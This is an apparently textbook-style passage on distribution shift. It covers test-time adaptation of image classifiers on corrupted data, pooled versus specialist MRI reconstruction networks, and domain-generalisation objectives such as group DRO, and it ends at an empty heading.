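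## Corrupted images in an unlabelled test stream

Test-time adaptation adjusts a network while it is in use, based on the unlabelled images it receives. A car with a classifier that recognises fog can load its fog parameters, but a service that labels uploaded photographs may have only a network trained on clean images, with no list of expected shifts and no classifier to detect them. However, the service often receives many images at once. If they were all taken through the same dirty lens, the batch contains more information about the shift than any single image does.

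Most experiments use ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. They applied fifteen types of corruption to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, at five severities each. Three types are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four are blur (defocus, glass, motion and zoom), four imitate weather or light (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. A developer who expects these corruptions could train on them, as in the experiments on blur and noise above, but test-time adaptation usually starts from a network trained only on clean images.

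### Statistics from the test batch

The simplest adaptation replaces the stored statistics in the batch normalisation layers with those of the current test batch. Each layer computes each channel's $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ as in training, over the channel's outputs at every position of every image in the test batch. The weights, scales and offsets do not change. This method has several names, including AdaBN and BN-Adapt. ARM-BN, which a later section describes, trains a network in advance to adapt this way.

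A channel's average output on one picture depends on both the objects in it and the corruption. Averaging over 200 varied pictures mostly cancels out the differences between objects, but a corruption that affects every picture in a similar way still changes the average. The new statistics undo part of that change without needing a label for the corruption.

### Tent

Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues published in 2021, also trains the scales and offsets. It has no labels to train on, so it tries to make the network's predictions more confident. It measures their uncertainty by the average entropy over the batch of $B$ pictures,

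$$H = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{c} p(c|x_i)\,\log p(c|x_i),$$

where $p(c|x_i)$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $c$. If the network is torn between "piano" at 0.6 and "organ" at 0.4, the entropy is 0.67. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.33. For each batch, Tent computes new statistics, makes its predictions, and takes one gradient step on the scales and offsets to lower $H$. It carries the changed values over to the next batch.

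Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested both methods on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. They started each test from the same wide ResNet, trained on clean images. Each batch held 200 images with the same corruption and severity. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over the 15 corruptions.

| Severity | Unadapted | Test-batch statistics | Tent |
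|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90 | 90.37 | 90.87 |
| 2 | 81.34 | 88.33 | 89.12 |
| 3 | 74.92 | 86.50 | 87.55 |
| 4 | 67.64 | 83.38 | 84.79 |
| 5 | 56.49 | 79.56 | 81.42 |

At severity 5, Tent raises accuracy by 24.9 points, and the new statistics alone raise it by 23.1. Averaged over all severities, the new statistics add 26 points on noise but fewer than 5 on weather, where the unadapted network was already fairly accurate. On the hardest combination, impulse noise at severity 5, accuracy rises from 27.08% to 63.73% with the new statistics and to 66.96% with Tent.

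### Where adaptation does harm or nothing

Tent lowered accuracy in 6 of the 75 combinations, and new statistics alone lowered it in 7. All of these were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or defocus blur, on which the unadapted network was at least 90% accurate. At the lowest brightness severity, new statistics lowered accuracy by 0.79 points and Tent by 1.14. When there is so little shift to correct, errors in estimating the statistics from 200 pictures can outweigh the benefit.

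Guha Majumdar and Saha also tested EATA, a version of Tent that trains only on pictures whose predictions are confident and differ from earlier ones. Its results differed from those of replacing the statistics alone by an average of only 0.09 points. They attribute this to EATA's filtering, and their settings suggest that the similarity threshold was too low. Their version skips a picture if its predicted probabilities have a cosine similarity above 0.05 with the running average of earlier predictions. With ten equally common classes, a confident prediction has a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ with that average, so the filter would reject nearly every picture after the first batch. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the similarity would be about 0.03 and the picture would pass. The result is therefore probably weak evidence of how EATA performs with a suitable threshold.

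Batch size made only a small difference to accuracy within a normal range. On six corruptions at severities 3 and 5, the accuracy with new statistics was 82.27% for batches of 32, 83.35% for 128 and 83.62% for 512. Tent scored 83.82%, 85.06% and 84.77% at the same batch sizes. Larger batches give better statistics, but they also mean Tent takes fewer training steps on the same number of pictures, which may explain its slight drop at 512.

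Tent can do worse than no adaptation when batches are very small. *Adapt in the Wild* tested a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation on ImageNet-C at severity 5. With one picture at a time, Tent's accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted network. In a test on Gaussian noise with batches of 1 to 64 pictures, accuracy fell sharply when batches had fewer than 8 pictures.

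A large batch can also cause errors if its pictures are too similar. When the test pictures arrived sorted by class, Tent scored 2.1%, compared with 18.0% without adaptation. The statistics of a batch of pianos reflect the pianos as well as the corruption, so normalising with those statistics removes information that the network needs to recognise a piano.

### One batch with several corruptions

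Suppose a share $w_d$ of the batch has corruption $d$, with mean $\mu_d$ and variance $\sigma_d^2$ in some channel. The statistics of the whole batch are then

$$\mu = \sum_d w_d\,\mu_d, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_d w_d\,\sigma_d^2 + \sum_d w_d\,(\mu_d-\mu)^2.$$

The earlier example of a channel that responds to edges shows the effect. Its outputs were 2, 2, 6 and 6 on clean photographs and 1, 1, 3 and 3 on blurred ones. The eight outputs together have a mean of 3 and a variance of 3.5.

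| Photographs | After normalisation | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| clean | −0.53, −0.53, 1.60, 1.60 | 0, 0, 1.60, 1.60 |
| blurred | −1.07, −1.07, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The blurred photographs all come out as zero, as they did with clean statistics, and the clean ones come out too strong. A larger batch would not help, because it would only estimate the wrong mean more precisely.

*Adapt in the Wild* mixed all fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions in one stream and compared the accuracy with the average from adapting to each corruption separately. For the ResNet-50 with batch normalisation, accuracy was lower on the mixed stream at severities 3 and 5, with both Tent and test-time training. Test-time training adapts a network by training it on a second task, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated.

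### PAN: statistics for each corruption

One reply is to sort the pictures by corruption before computing any statistics. Camuffo, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Model Robustness to Input Corruptions by Per-corruption Adaptation of Normalization Statistics*, call their version PAN. It extends the idea of stored statistics for each weather condition by continuing to update them during use:

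1. Before deployment, train a small network to recognise the corruption in a picture. For each corruption $k$ on the list, store the average $\bar z_k$ of the features that this network computes.
2. Give every corruption its own copy of the main network's clean statistics.
3. For each test picture, compute its features $z$ and find the corruption whose $\bar z_k$ is nearest.
4. Update that corruption's statistics with the picture, load them into the main network and classify.

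PAN needs a list of the corruptions and examples of each, but no new class labels. On a ResNet-50, a set of batch normalisation parameters takes up 0.20 MB, compared with 97.7 MB for the whole network. Recognising the corruption adds 0.06 milliseconds to the 1.54 needed for each picture. Similar corruptions, such as Gaussian and shot noise, have features that are close together, so the router is most likely to confuse corruptions that need similar statistics anyway.

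On ImageNet-C, PAN raised accuracy from 31.7% to 39.0% for a ResNet-18, but only from 46.1% to 47.7% for a ResNet-50. Camuffo and colleagues also report that the ResNet-50's mean corruption error fell from 80.6 to 66.0, a much larger improvement. The two ResNet-50 results are hard to reconcile if they start from the same network, because an 18% drop in mean corruption error should come with a similar drop in the ordinary error rate, which fell by only 3%. The baseline of 80.6 probably comes from a weaker set of weights, so the 1.6-point gain in accuracy is the safer estimate for this architecture.

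Training a ResNet-50 directly on the test corruptions gave a mean corruption error of 61.4, lower than PAN's 66.0. When Camuffo and colleagues added PAN to a network trained with three methods of altering the pictures, the error fell from 56.1 to 49.4. A developer who can retrain the network therefore has good reason to do so first and add separate statistics afterwards.

### Why some methods do nothing on a transformer

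Most vision transformers use layer normalisation, which computes a mean and variance for each image patch from the numbers that represent it. These layers store no statistics from training, so there are none to replace, and other images in the batch don't affect them. Tent could train the layers' scales and offsets, but its standard code trains only batch normalisation layers, so it changes nothing in a network that has none.

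*Adapting Without Gradients* (Khazem and Mohamed Serouis, 2026) compares two ResNets that use batch normalisation with four networks that use layer normalisation (three transformers and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network). The table gives average accuracy in per cent over 19 corruptions at five severities. CIFAR-100-C is the corrupted version of CIFAR-100.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, batch norm. | CIFAR-10-C, layer norm. | CIFAR-100-C, batch norm. | CIFAR-100-C, layer norm. |
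|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 72.0 | 86.7 | 48.4 | 65.1 |
| Tent | 85.7 | 86.7 | 62.9 | 65.1 |
| SAR | 85.7 | 87.3 | 62.9 | 66.1 |
| CASTER | 85.7 | 87.4 | 63.4 | 68.1 |

SAR is a variant of Tent that can train any of the usual normalisation layers. CASTER, Khazem and Mohamed Serouis's own method, leaves the whole network frozen. It stores the mean $\mu_c$ and the spread of the final features for every class $c$. From each test batch it estimates how the features as a whole have stretched ($A$) and shifted ($b$). It then moves each stored mean to $A\mu_c + b$ and assigns each image to the class that fits best.

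CASTER needs enough pictures to estimate how the classes have moved. On ImageNet-C, with 64 pictures per batch and 1,000 classes, using it on every batch lowered accuracy by 21.2 points. A built-in check avoids this loss by rejecting unreliable batches and returning the frozen network's answer. The check works poorly for Tent, accepting only 4.3% of Tent's updates and keeping 0.6% of the available gain.

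Tent works with layer normalisation once a developer gives it the right parameters, but not reliably. *Adapt in the Wild* tested it on the mixed ImageNet-C stream with a vision transformer and with a ResNet-50 that uses group normalisation, which computes statistics over groups of channels within each image.

| Method | ResNet-50, severity 3 | ResNet-50, severity 5 | Transformer, severity 3 | Transformer, severity 5 |
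|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 54.0 | 30.6 | 53.8 | 29.9 |
| Tent | 33.1 | 13.4 | 70.2 | 16.5 |
| SAR | 57.4 | 38.3 | 70.7 | 57.1 |
| SAR² | 59.8 | 43.3 | 72.9 | 61.2 |

Tent raises the transformer's accuracy by 16 points at severity 3 but lowers it by 13 at severity 5. The drop can happen because Tent minimizes the entropy of the network's predictions, and a network that predicts the same class for every image with complete confidence has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible. Tent can therefore lower its loss by moving the network towards that useless solution. In a test on strong Gaussian noise, the predictions did converge on a single class, just after the gradients had become very large.

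SAR skips images with high entropy because they often produce such gradients. It also looks for scales and offsets where a small change hardly affects the entropy, and restores the original values if the entropy falls suspiciously low. SAR² adds one penalty when the average of all the classes' features is too similar to the features of one class, and another when different features carry the same information.

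### MoETTA: several directions of adaptation

Even a stable method has to find one set of scales and offsets for the whole mixture. MGTTA (Deng and colleagues, 2025) scored 71.3% when adapting to one corruption at a time and 65.9% on the mixture. In *MoETTA*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by comparing the changes that Tent makes to a transformer on each corruption. The cosine similarity between these changes averaged 0.69, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. The average direction would therefore still suit most corruptions fairly well, but a few pairs had a similarity near zero.

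MoETTA gives each layer normalisation several small experts, so that different pictures can change different parameters:

1. Average the lists of numbers for all patches of the picture.
2. Feed this average to a linear router, which assigns a probability to each expert, and select the most probable one.
3. Normalise with $(\gamma + \gamma_k)\,\hat{x} + (\beta + \beta_k)$, where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the frozen original values and $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ belong to the selected expert $k$.
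4. Train the experts and routers to lower the entropy, using only the more confident pictures.

All the experts start at zero, so the network initially behaves as it did before they were added. A term in the loss stops the routers from sending every picture to the same expert. For $N$ experts, this term is $N\sum_k F_k P_k$, where $F_k$ is the share of pictures sent to expert $k$ and $P_k$ is the average probability that the router gives that expert. Unlike PAN, MoETTA needs no list of corruptions. On the fifteen corruptions, it worked best with nine experts, so the experts can't correspond to the corruptions one to one.

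Fan and colleagues tested MoETTA on three mixed streams. The first contains the ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5. The second, "potpourri", adds drawings, artistic renditions and photographs that are unusually hard to classify. The third, "potpourri+", adds the clean ImageNet validation images to potpourri. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a vision transformer with batches of 64.

| Method | Fifteen corruptions | Potpourri | Potpourri+ |
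|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 55.52 | 54.18 | 55.92 |
| Tent | 63.20 | 60.99 | 62.28 |
| EATA | 64.28 | 61.99 | 63.17 |
| MGTTA | 66.20 | 62.98 | 64.35 |
| MoETTA | 67.20 | 65.12 | 66.15 |

MoETTA beats MGTTA by 1 to 2 points and EATA by about 3. MGTTA must first be trained on extra images. MoETTA takes 2.5 times as long as the unadapted network, and Tent takes 2.3 times as long. Tent does far better here than on the *Adapt in the Wild* transformer at the same severity. Fan and colleagues used stronger starting weights and tuned Tent's step size. Doubling the best step size would have reduced Tent's accuracy from 63.1% to 53.6%.

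Removing the experts lowered MoETTA's accuracy to 22.4%, but this overstates their contribution, since EATA reaches 64.3% with ordinary layers and a smaller training step. In a more informative test, the experts remained but the entropy loss no longer trained the routers. Accuracy fell from 67.3% to 65.2%, so learning where to send each picture added about 2 points.

### One picture at a time

Some applications must classify each picture before the next one arrives. For each picture, MEMO makes 64 altered copies, using changes such as crops and colour shifts. It averages the network's predictions for the copies, takes a training step to lower the entropy of that average, and then classifies the original. DDA keeps the network fixed and uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make the picture look more like the training data. Both methods process each picture independently.

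*Adapt in the Wild* compared these methods on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with one corruption per stream. The times are for 50,000 images on a ResNet-50 with group normalisation.

| Method | ResNet-50, batch norm. (%) | Transformer (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0 | 29.9 | – |
| Tent | 0.1 | 47.7 | 110 |
| MEMO | 23.9 | 39.1 | 55,980 |
| DDA | 27.3 | 36.1 | 146,220 |
| SAR² | – | 67.4 | 226 |

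MEMO takes more than a second per image and DDA nearly three seconds, but the order and mixture of the images don't affect their results. Both methods score essentially the same when all fifteen corruptions share a stream. SAR² is far more accurate because it keeps what it learned from earlier images, which all had the same corruption in this test. On the mixed stream it scored 61.2%, still well ahead of MEMO and DDA, but it would have no such advantage on the first image it received. PAN could use its stored statistics on a single image if the corruption is on its list.

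### Clean pictures and forgetting

A stream of test pictures will often contain clean ones. Guha Majumdar and Saha did not test clean batches, but brightness at severity 1 comes close, and there Tent cost 1.14 points. If a clean batch loses as much and a severity-5 batch gains the average 24.93, Tent pays off once more than

$$\frac{1.14}{1.14+24.93} \approx 4.4\%$$

of the batches are heavily corrupted. This assumes that each batch contains only one kind of picture.

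The loss can be much larger on real photographs. VizWiz contains pictures taken by blind people, and many of the pictures are blurred, dark or badly framed. Camuffo and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on them and reported its accuracy on clean and flawed pictures separately.

| Method | Clean (%) | Flawed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 42.8 | 33.2 |
| Test-batch statistics | 32.9 | 22.2 |
| PAN | 47.9 | 39.3 |

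Using test-batch statistics lowers the score by 9.9 points on clean pictures and 11 on flawed ones. Batches that mix several flaws, or contain many pictures of one class, would produce such losses. PAN gains 5.1 points even on clean pictures, perhaps because ordinary VizWiz photographs also differ from those in ImageNet, so statistics from the new source suit them better.

What remains after the stream returns to clean data depends on what the method stores. Test-batch statistics leave no trace, because the next batch produces new ones. Tent's trained scales and offsets do carry over and could suit clean pictures less well. EATA discourages this by adding a penalty to its loss,

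$$\lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^0)^2,$$

where $\theta_i^0$ is the original value of a scale or offset and $F_i$ estimates how much the network's predictions on clean pictures depend on it.

Guha Majumdar and Saha ran Tent for 256 batches through six corruptions at severity 5 without resetting it. When Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, accuracy was 76.37%, compared with 74.37% the first time. Tent had therefore lost no accuracy on Gaussian noise, but the stream never returned to clean images.

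On harder streams, adapting to one corruption can lower accuracy on later ones. *Adapt in the Wild* tested a ResNet-50 with group normalisation on images sorted by class. SAR averaged 37.2% accuracy when it restarted for each corruption, but 27.4% when it carried its changes from one corruption to the next. SAR² fell less, from 51.7% to 49.3%.

The potpourri+ stream includes 50,000 clean pictures among its 888,389, but Fan and colleagues give no separate score for them. Comparing the overall scores on potpourri+ and on potpourri, which leaves out the clean pictures, gives a rough estimate of accuracy on them. The estimate is 85.1% for the unadapted network and 83.4% for MoETTA, assuming that adding clean pictures did not change MoETTA's accuracy on the others. But a change of 0.1 points in either of MoETTA's overall scores would move its estimate by about 1.7 points, so the apparent loss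 may not be real.

If the system can recognise clean images, a developer can limit the damage as DISC does, by reloading the original normalisation parameters for those images. PAN's recogniser could recognise clean images if "clean" were on its list.

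## Scans from different MRI machines

In the largest experiments on reconstructing magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans, one network trained on all the scans together did about as well on each kind of scan as a network trained on that kind alone. The file from an MRI scan normally records the scanner, the body part and the settings, so a hospital could use this information to choose a separate network, or separate parameters, for each kind of scan, but neither was necessary in these experiments.

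### Filling in the missing part of a scan

An MRI scanner does not record an image directly. It measures how much each pattern of stripes, from broad to fine, contributes to the image, and a Fourier transform turns the full set of measurements into a picture. The scanner collects the measurements line by line, which makes scanning slow. In fourfold accelerated MRI it collects only a quarter of the lines, and a network estimates the complete image from them. If $x$ is the image, receiver coil $i$ supplies

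$$y_i = M F S_i\, x + \text{noise},$$

where $S_i$ describes how sensitive the coil is at each point, $F$ is the Fourier transform and $M$ removes the lines that the scanner skipped. Developers make training examples by deleting lines from complete scans.

A U-Net, a convolutional network common in medical imaging, cleans up a poor image made without the missing lines. A VarNet alternates such cleaning with steps that make the image fit the measured lines more closely. The usual score is structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 when the reconstruction and the true image are identical.

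The shifts are changes in anatomy, scanner and contrast. Contrast depends on the scanner's settings, which determine whether, for example, fat or fluid looks bright or dark. None of these kinds of scan is the clean one, so the only loss in performance to measure is how far the single network falls behind each specialist.

### Mixing two kinds of scan

*Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap* (Zalbagi Darestani, Liu and Heckel, 2022) first measured how much worse a U-Net performs when it is trained on a different kind of scan from the one it is tested on. For each pair of scan types, the table gives SSIM on the second.

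| Pair of scans | Trained on the second kind | Trained on the first kind |
|---|---|---|
| Knees, brains | 0.919 | 0.852 |
| Knees from New York, knees from Stanford | 0.716 | 0.683 |
| Brains in two contrasts | 0.903 | 0.851 |
| Knees at fourfold and twofold acceleration | 0.900 | 0.839 |

They then trained U-Nets on mixtures of each pair in varying proportions. As the share of the second kind of scan grew, the score on it rose while the score on the first stayed about the same. At some intermediate proportion, the network roughly matched both specialists. If the two kinds of scan had interfered with each other, gains on one would have come with losses on the other.

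### Pooling many datasets

Lin and Heckel (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, tested pooling on a much larger scale, with 17 datasets containing about 500,000 slices (two-dimensional images). They began with fastMRI, a large public collection of scans, and split it by anatomy (knees and brains), by contrast (two types of knee scan), and by magnet strength (stronger and weaker). For each split, they trained a specialist on each part and one network on both, using about 2,000 slices from every combination of scanner and contrast. The single network had essentially the same SSIM as the specialists in every case, whether the models were U-Nets, VarNets or vision transformers.

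They also trained one U-Net on knee scans at four acceleration factors.

| Acceleration | Specialist (SSIM) | One network for all four (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.945 | 0.944 |
| 4 | 0.903 | 0.902 |
| 8 | 0.867 | 0.866 |
| 16 | 0.828 | 0.829 |

The largest experiment used 13 datasets with 413,000 slices to train each architecture. The next table gives the VarNet's results on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that agrees fairly well with radiologists' ratings. Lower scores are better. The last three columns show results on datasets outside those 13.

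| Trained on | fastMRI knees | fastMRI brains | CC-359, side view | Stanford 2D | M4Raw GRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastMRI knees | 0.209 | 0.226 | 0.306 | 0.244 | 0.344 |
| fastMRI brains | 0.246 | 0.206 | 0.251 | 0.241 | 0.273 |
| Thirteen datasets | 0.210 | 0.206 | 0.173 | 0.228 | 0.269 |
| The dataset in the column | 0.209 | 0.206 | 0.161 | 0.226 | 0.219 |

The pooled VarNet matches the specialists on fastMRI and beats both on the other datasets. The large improvement on CC-359 is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the 13 datasets include other views from the same collection of brain scans. The improvement is smaller on Stanford 2D, which is a more independent test.

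Pooled training may have made the U-Net somewhat less accurate. On a measure of sharp errors in the image, the pooled U-Net was 4% worse than the knee specialist and 8% worse than the brain specialist. The pooled VarNet was within 1% of both.

### Why pooling cost so little

An incomplete knee scan hardly ever looks like an incomplete brain scan, so any loss from training one network on both should be practical rather than unavoidable, in the sense defined earlier.

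Lin and Heckel illustrate this with a simple problem in which two shifts differ only in how noisy they are. Suppose the signal has a variance of 1 in each of the directions where it can vary, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The best linear rule discards everything outside those directions and multiplies the rest by $\alpha = 1/(1+\sigma^2)$. Its squared error per direction is

$$(1-\alpha)^2 + \alpha^2\sigma^2.$$

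With noise variances of 0.25 and 1, the best multipliers are 0.8 and 0.5, which give errors of 0.20 and 0.50. The best single multiplier for an equal mix of both is about 0.62, which does worse on each shift, with errors of 0.24 and 0.53. A non-linear rule avoids this extra error by estimating the noise level from the part of the input outside the signal's directions, which is pure noise, and choosing the matching multiplier.

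With real scans, too, the best treatment varies between shifts. An older reconstruction method has one setting that controls how strongly it smooths the image. Lin and Heckel found that 0.01 worked better than 0.001 on one group of knee scans (SSIM 0.792 against 0.788), while 0.001 worked better on another (0.609 against 0.602). Both differences were small.

These results fit two explanations. The network may have learned one rule that suits every scan, or it may internally detect the kind of scan and adjust its processing. Lin and Heckel suspect that reconstruction networks learn small local patterns, which different images can share. This would favour the first explanation, but their experiments don't distinguish between the two.

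A network trained on both kinds of scan sees more images than either specialist, and this extra data could hide any harm from sharing one network. To test this, the researchers also trained a network on a random half of the combined data. It did about as well as the specialists. More data would have improved any of these networks only slightly, so the extra data could not have offset much interference.

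Spare capacity doesn't seem to be essential either. Lin and Heckel repeated the comparison with a U-Net of only 757,000 parameters, down from 124 million in their largest experiment, and the single network was still at least as good as the specialists. The same was true with smaller training sets.

### Uneven data and disease

A pooled network might perform poorly on a kind of scan that is rare in its training data, as the generalist for nine image datasets did on the smallest dataset. But when Lin and Heckel made one kind of scan about ten times rarer than the other, the single U-Net still performed about as well as the specialists on both.

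In *MosaicMRI*, Arguello, Tinaz and colleagues (2026) used a much more uneven collection, with 1,576 scans of spines but only 61 of elbows and 19 of lower legs. They report that a VarNet, a U-Net and a vision transformer each gave better results when trained on all anatomies together than when trained on each anatomy separately. A network trained only on a rare anatomy has very few scans to learn from, so extra data probably matters more here than in Lin and Heckel's main experiments. Arguello and colleagues also compared selected subsets of the data and conclude that the gains come partly from structure that different anatomies share.

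Disease is a harder case because a network trained only on healthy tissue might smooth away a small tumour. Lin and Heckel trained networks on 4,500 brain slices without visible disease, and others on the same slices plus 2,500 with disease. They measured SSIM only inside the diseased region. For regions covering at most 1% of the image, both VarNets averaged about 0.948. On the few regions that both reconstructed badly, neither was consistently better. SSIM does not measure whether a radiologist would reach the same diagnosis, so the test does not rule out that a network could hide a rare but important detail.

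### Results in favour of separate parameters

In some studies, pooling made results worse. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Seeking Common Ground While Reserving Differences*, trained networks on 800 slices each of knees, brains and hearts. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels at fourfold acceleration. An increase of 1 decibel means about 21% less squared error.

| Network | Parameters | Knee | Brain | Heart |
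|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 1.71 million | 36.08 | 39.19 | 40.30 |
| One pooled network | 0.57 million | 35.79 | 38.68 | 39.35 |
| Pooled, with extra shared layers | 0.76 million | 35.49 | 38.25 | 38.82 |
| Separate normalisation per anatomy | 0.58 million | 35.95 | 38.91 | 39.57 |
| Separate normalisation and small layers per anatomy | 0.77 million | 36.50 | 40.15 | 40.49 |

The pooled network scores 0.3 to 0.95 decibels lower than the specialists, while the network with small layers for each anatomy beats them all with less than half their parameters. Adding the same kind of layers to the pooled network without reserving each for one anatomy made it worse, so the extra parameters alone don't explain the improvement.

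Two details of the training weaken the case for separate layers. First, the networks with anatomy-specific parts started from the trained pooled network's weights and trained for another 150 epochs, so they had more training than the pooled network. Second, Yan and colleagues filled each training batch with a single anatomy. If the pooled network used ordinary stored statistics in testing, its batch normalisation layers normalised with one anatomy's statistics at a time in training but with an average over all three in testing. Wu and Johnson found that this kind of mismatch can do considerable harm. Separate normalisation removes the mismatch, and recovers about half of the pooled network's deficit on knees and brains but only a quarter on hearts.

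*Universal Undersampled MRI Reconstruction* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used far more data, over 270,000 slices each of brains and knees, but a network of only 145,000 parameters. The pooled network scored less than 0.1 decibels below the specialists at fourfold acceleration, and 0.5 decibels below on brains and 0.3 on knees at sixfold. Adding separate normalisation for each anatomy raised the pooled network's scores by 0.8 to 2.0 decibels, putting it well above the specialists. However, neither the original pooled network nor the specialists had normalisation layers, so the improvement could come from normalisation itself rather than from separating it by anatomy.

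Network size may explain part of the disagreement with Lin and Heckel, whose smallest U-Net had five times as many parameters as Liu and colleagues' network. It explains Yan and colleagues' results less convincingly, since their network was nearly as large as that U-Net. Their small training sets aren't a conclusive explanation either, because Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues generally trained on only 300 to 400 slices. Both contrary studies also differ in simulating scans with a single receiver coil. Several coils give overlapping measurements that determine more of the image, so the network may have less to fill in and training on different anatomies may cause less conflict. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

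*MoRE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to *Mixture of Robust Experts*, also does better than a pooled network, this time with several coils. It gives a VarNet several versions of the layers that produce the image and a router to choose between them. Li and colleagues trained it on 400 scans of seven kinds at eightfold acceleration. Its PSNR was 0.4 to 1.0 decibels higher than a pooled VarNet's on every kind, though its SSIM was slightly lower on two. They trained no specialists, and their system has more parameters in total, so the result does not show that pooling caused a loss. The router received no labels, yet the features it computed clearly separated the kinds of scan, which shows that a network can infer the kind.

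### Adding a new kind of scan

Separate parameters have a practical advantage when a new kind of scan arrives after training. When Lin and Heckel fine-tuned their pooled networks on one new dataset at a time, each network improved on that dataset and got worse on all the others.

Liu and colleagues avoided this by freezing their shared network and training only a new set of normalisation scales and offsets, 1,280 numbers in all. At fourfold acceleration, the adapted network scored 37.30 decibels on hearts and 31.61 on prostates, compared with 37.05 and 30.91 for specialist networks trained from scratch. The specialists again lacked normalisation layers, which may explain the difference. Adding the new set cannot change the scores on brains and knees, as with DISC's separate statistics for each weather.

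*Undersampled MRI Reconstruction with Side Information-Guided Normalisation* (2022) proposes setting a network's normalisation parameters from information recorded with the scan. *SDUM* (2025) describes a single network for heart scans that takes the sampling pattern and acceleration factor as inputs, on the hypothesis that all the scans share the same anatomy even when it is measured in different ways.

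## New hospitals, cameras and laboratories

Liu and colleagues could fit new normalisation parameters to hearts and prostates because they had scans of both. A company that sells a tumour classifier to hundreds of hospitals can't do this for every hospital. It expects images to differ between hospitals, and it knows which hospital each training image came from. But many of the images in use will come from hospitals absent from training, and the company will have no parameters fitted to those hospitals.

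When a network has to work on the first image it receives from a new hospital, the problem is called domain generalisation. The hospital can often supply a batch of unlabelled images, which makes test-time adaptation possible.

### Two datasets from WILDS

WILDS, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arose in practice. One, Camelyon17, contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue, and the network has to decide whether each shows a tumour. The domains are hospitals, which stain and scan their slides differently.

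Another dataset, iWildCam, contains photographs from camera traps, which take a picture when an animal passes. The network classifies the species, and each camera is a domain with its own background and lighting. Because some species appear far more often than others, researchers report the macro F1 score as well as accuracy. Macro F1 combines missed animals and false identifications into one score per species, then averages these scores so that rare species count as much as common ones.

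### Four training objectives

Pooled training ignores the domain labels and produces a generalist. Let $L_d(\theta)$ be the average loss on domain $d$ for a network with weights $\theta$, and let $w_d$ be that domain's share of the training images. Pooled training solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_d w_d\,L_d(\theta).$$

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss on the worst domain instead:

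$$\min_\theta \max_d L_d(\theta).$$

In the version by Sagawa and colleagues, the training program keeps a weight $q_d$ for each domain $d$. After each batch, it multiplies $q_d$ by $e^{\eta L_d}$, where $\eta$ is a small constant, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. It then updates the network to lower $\sum_d q_d L_d$. Multi-distribution learning algorithms work similarly, but in this version the developer deploys only the final network.

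Domain-adversarial training (DANN) tries to remove information about the domain from the network's features. It splits the network into a feature extractor $Q$ and a classifier $F$, and adds a second classifier $D$ that guesses the domain from the features:

$$\min_{Q,F}\;\max_D\;\Big[L_{\text{class}}\big(F(Q(x)),y\big)-\lambda\,L_{\text{domain}}\big(D(Q(x)),d\big)\Big].$$

Training makes $D$ better at recognising the domain and at the same time changes $Q$ so that $D$ fails. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight this gets relative to the main task. After training, the developer discards $D$.

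Correlation alignment (CORAL) has a similar aim but needs no second classifier. It measures how the $k$ features vary together in each domain, which gives a covariance matrix $C_i$ for domain $i$, and penalises differences between domains:

$$\frac{1}{4k^2}\sum_{a,b}\big(C_i[a,b]-C_j[a,b]\big)^2.$$

Suppose two features each have variance 1 in both hospitals, but their covariance is 0.8 in one and 0 in the other. The penalty is then $2\times0.64/16=0.08$.

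A bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007 motivates this kind of alignment. The error on a new domain is at most the error on the training domain, plus a distance between the two distributions, plus a term $\lambda^*$ that accounts for differences in how the domains label their inputs. Features that are distributed similarly in every domain make the distance small. However, training can only align the domains in the training data, and data from a new hospital may still look different.

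### When the worst hospital improves and the average falls

In a made-up example, a classifier's only input is how dark the tissue in an image is. At hospital A, healthy tissue is spread evenly between 0 and 4 on a darkness scale and tumours between 4 and 8. Hospital B uses a stronger stain, which adds 2 to every value. Half the images at each hospital show tumours, and hospital A supplies 90% of the training images.

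The classifier predicts "tumour" above a threshold $t$. For $t$ between 4 and 6, its error is $(t-4)/8$ at A and $(6-t)/8$ at B. Pooled training gives $t=4$, which eliminates the error at A, the larger hospital. Group DRO gives $t=5$, which makes the error equal at both. The last two columns give accuracy at new hospitals whose stain adds 1 or 4.

| Training | A | B | Average | New, stain adds 1 | New, stain adds 4 |
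|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, $t=4$ | 100% | 75% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 50% |
| Group DRO, $t=5$ | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 100% | 62.5% |

Group DRO protects the worst training domain, which helps on new domains only if they resemble it. It raises the worst-hospital accuracy by 12.5 points and lowers the average by 10. It also does better at both new hospitals in the table, but it would do worse at a new hospital with the same stain as A.

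### Pooled training is hard to beat

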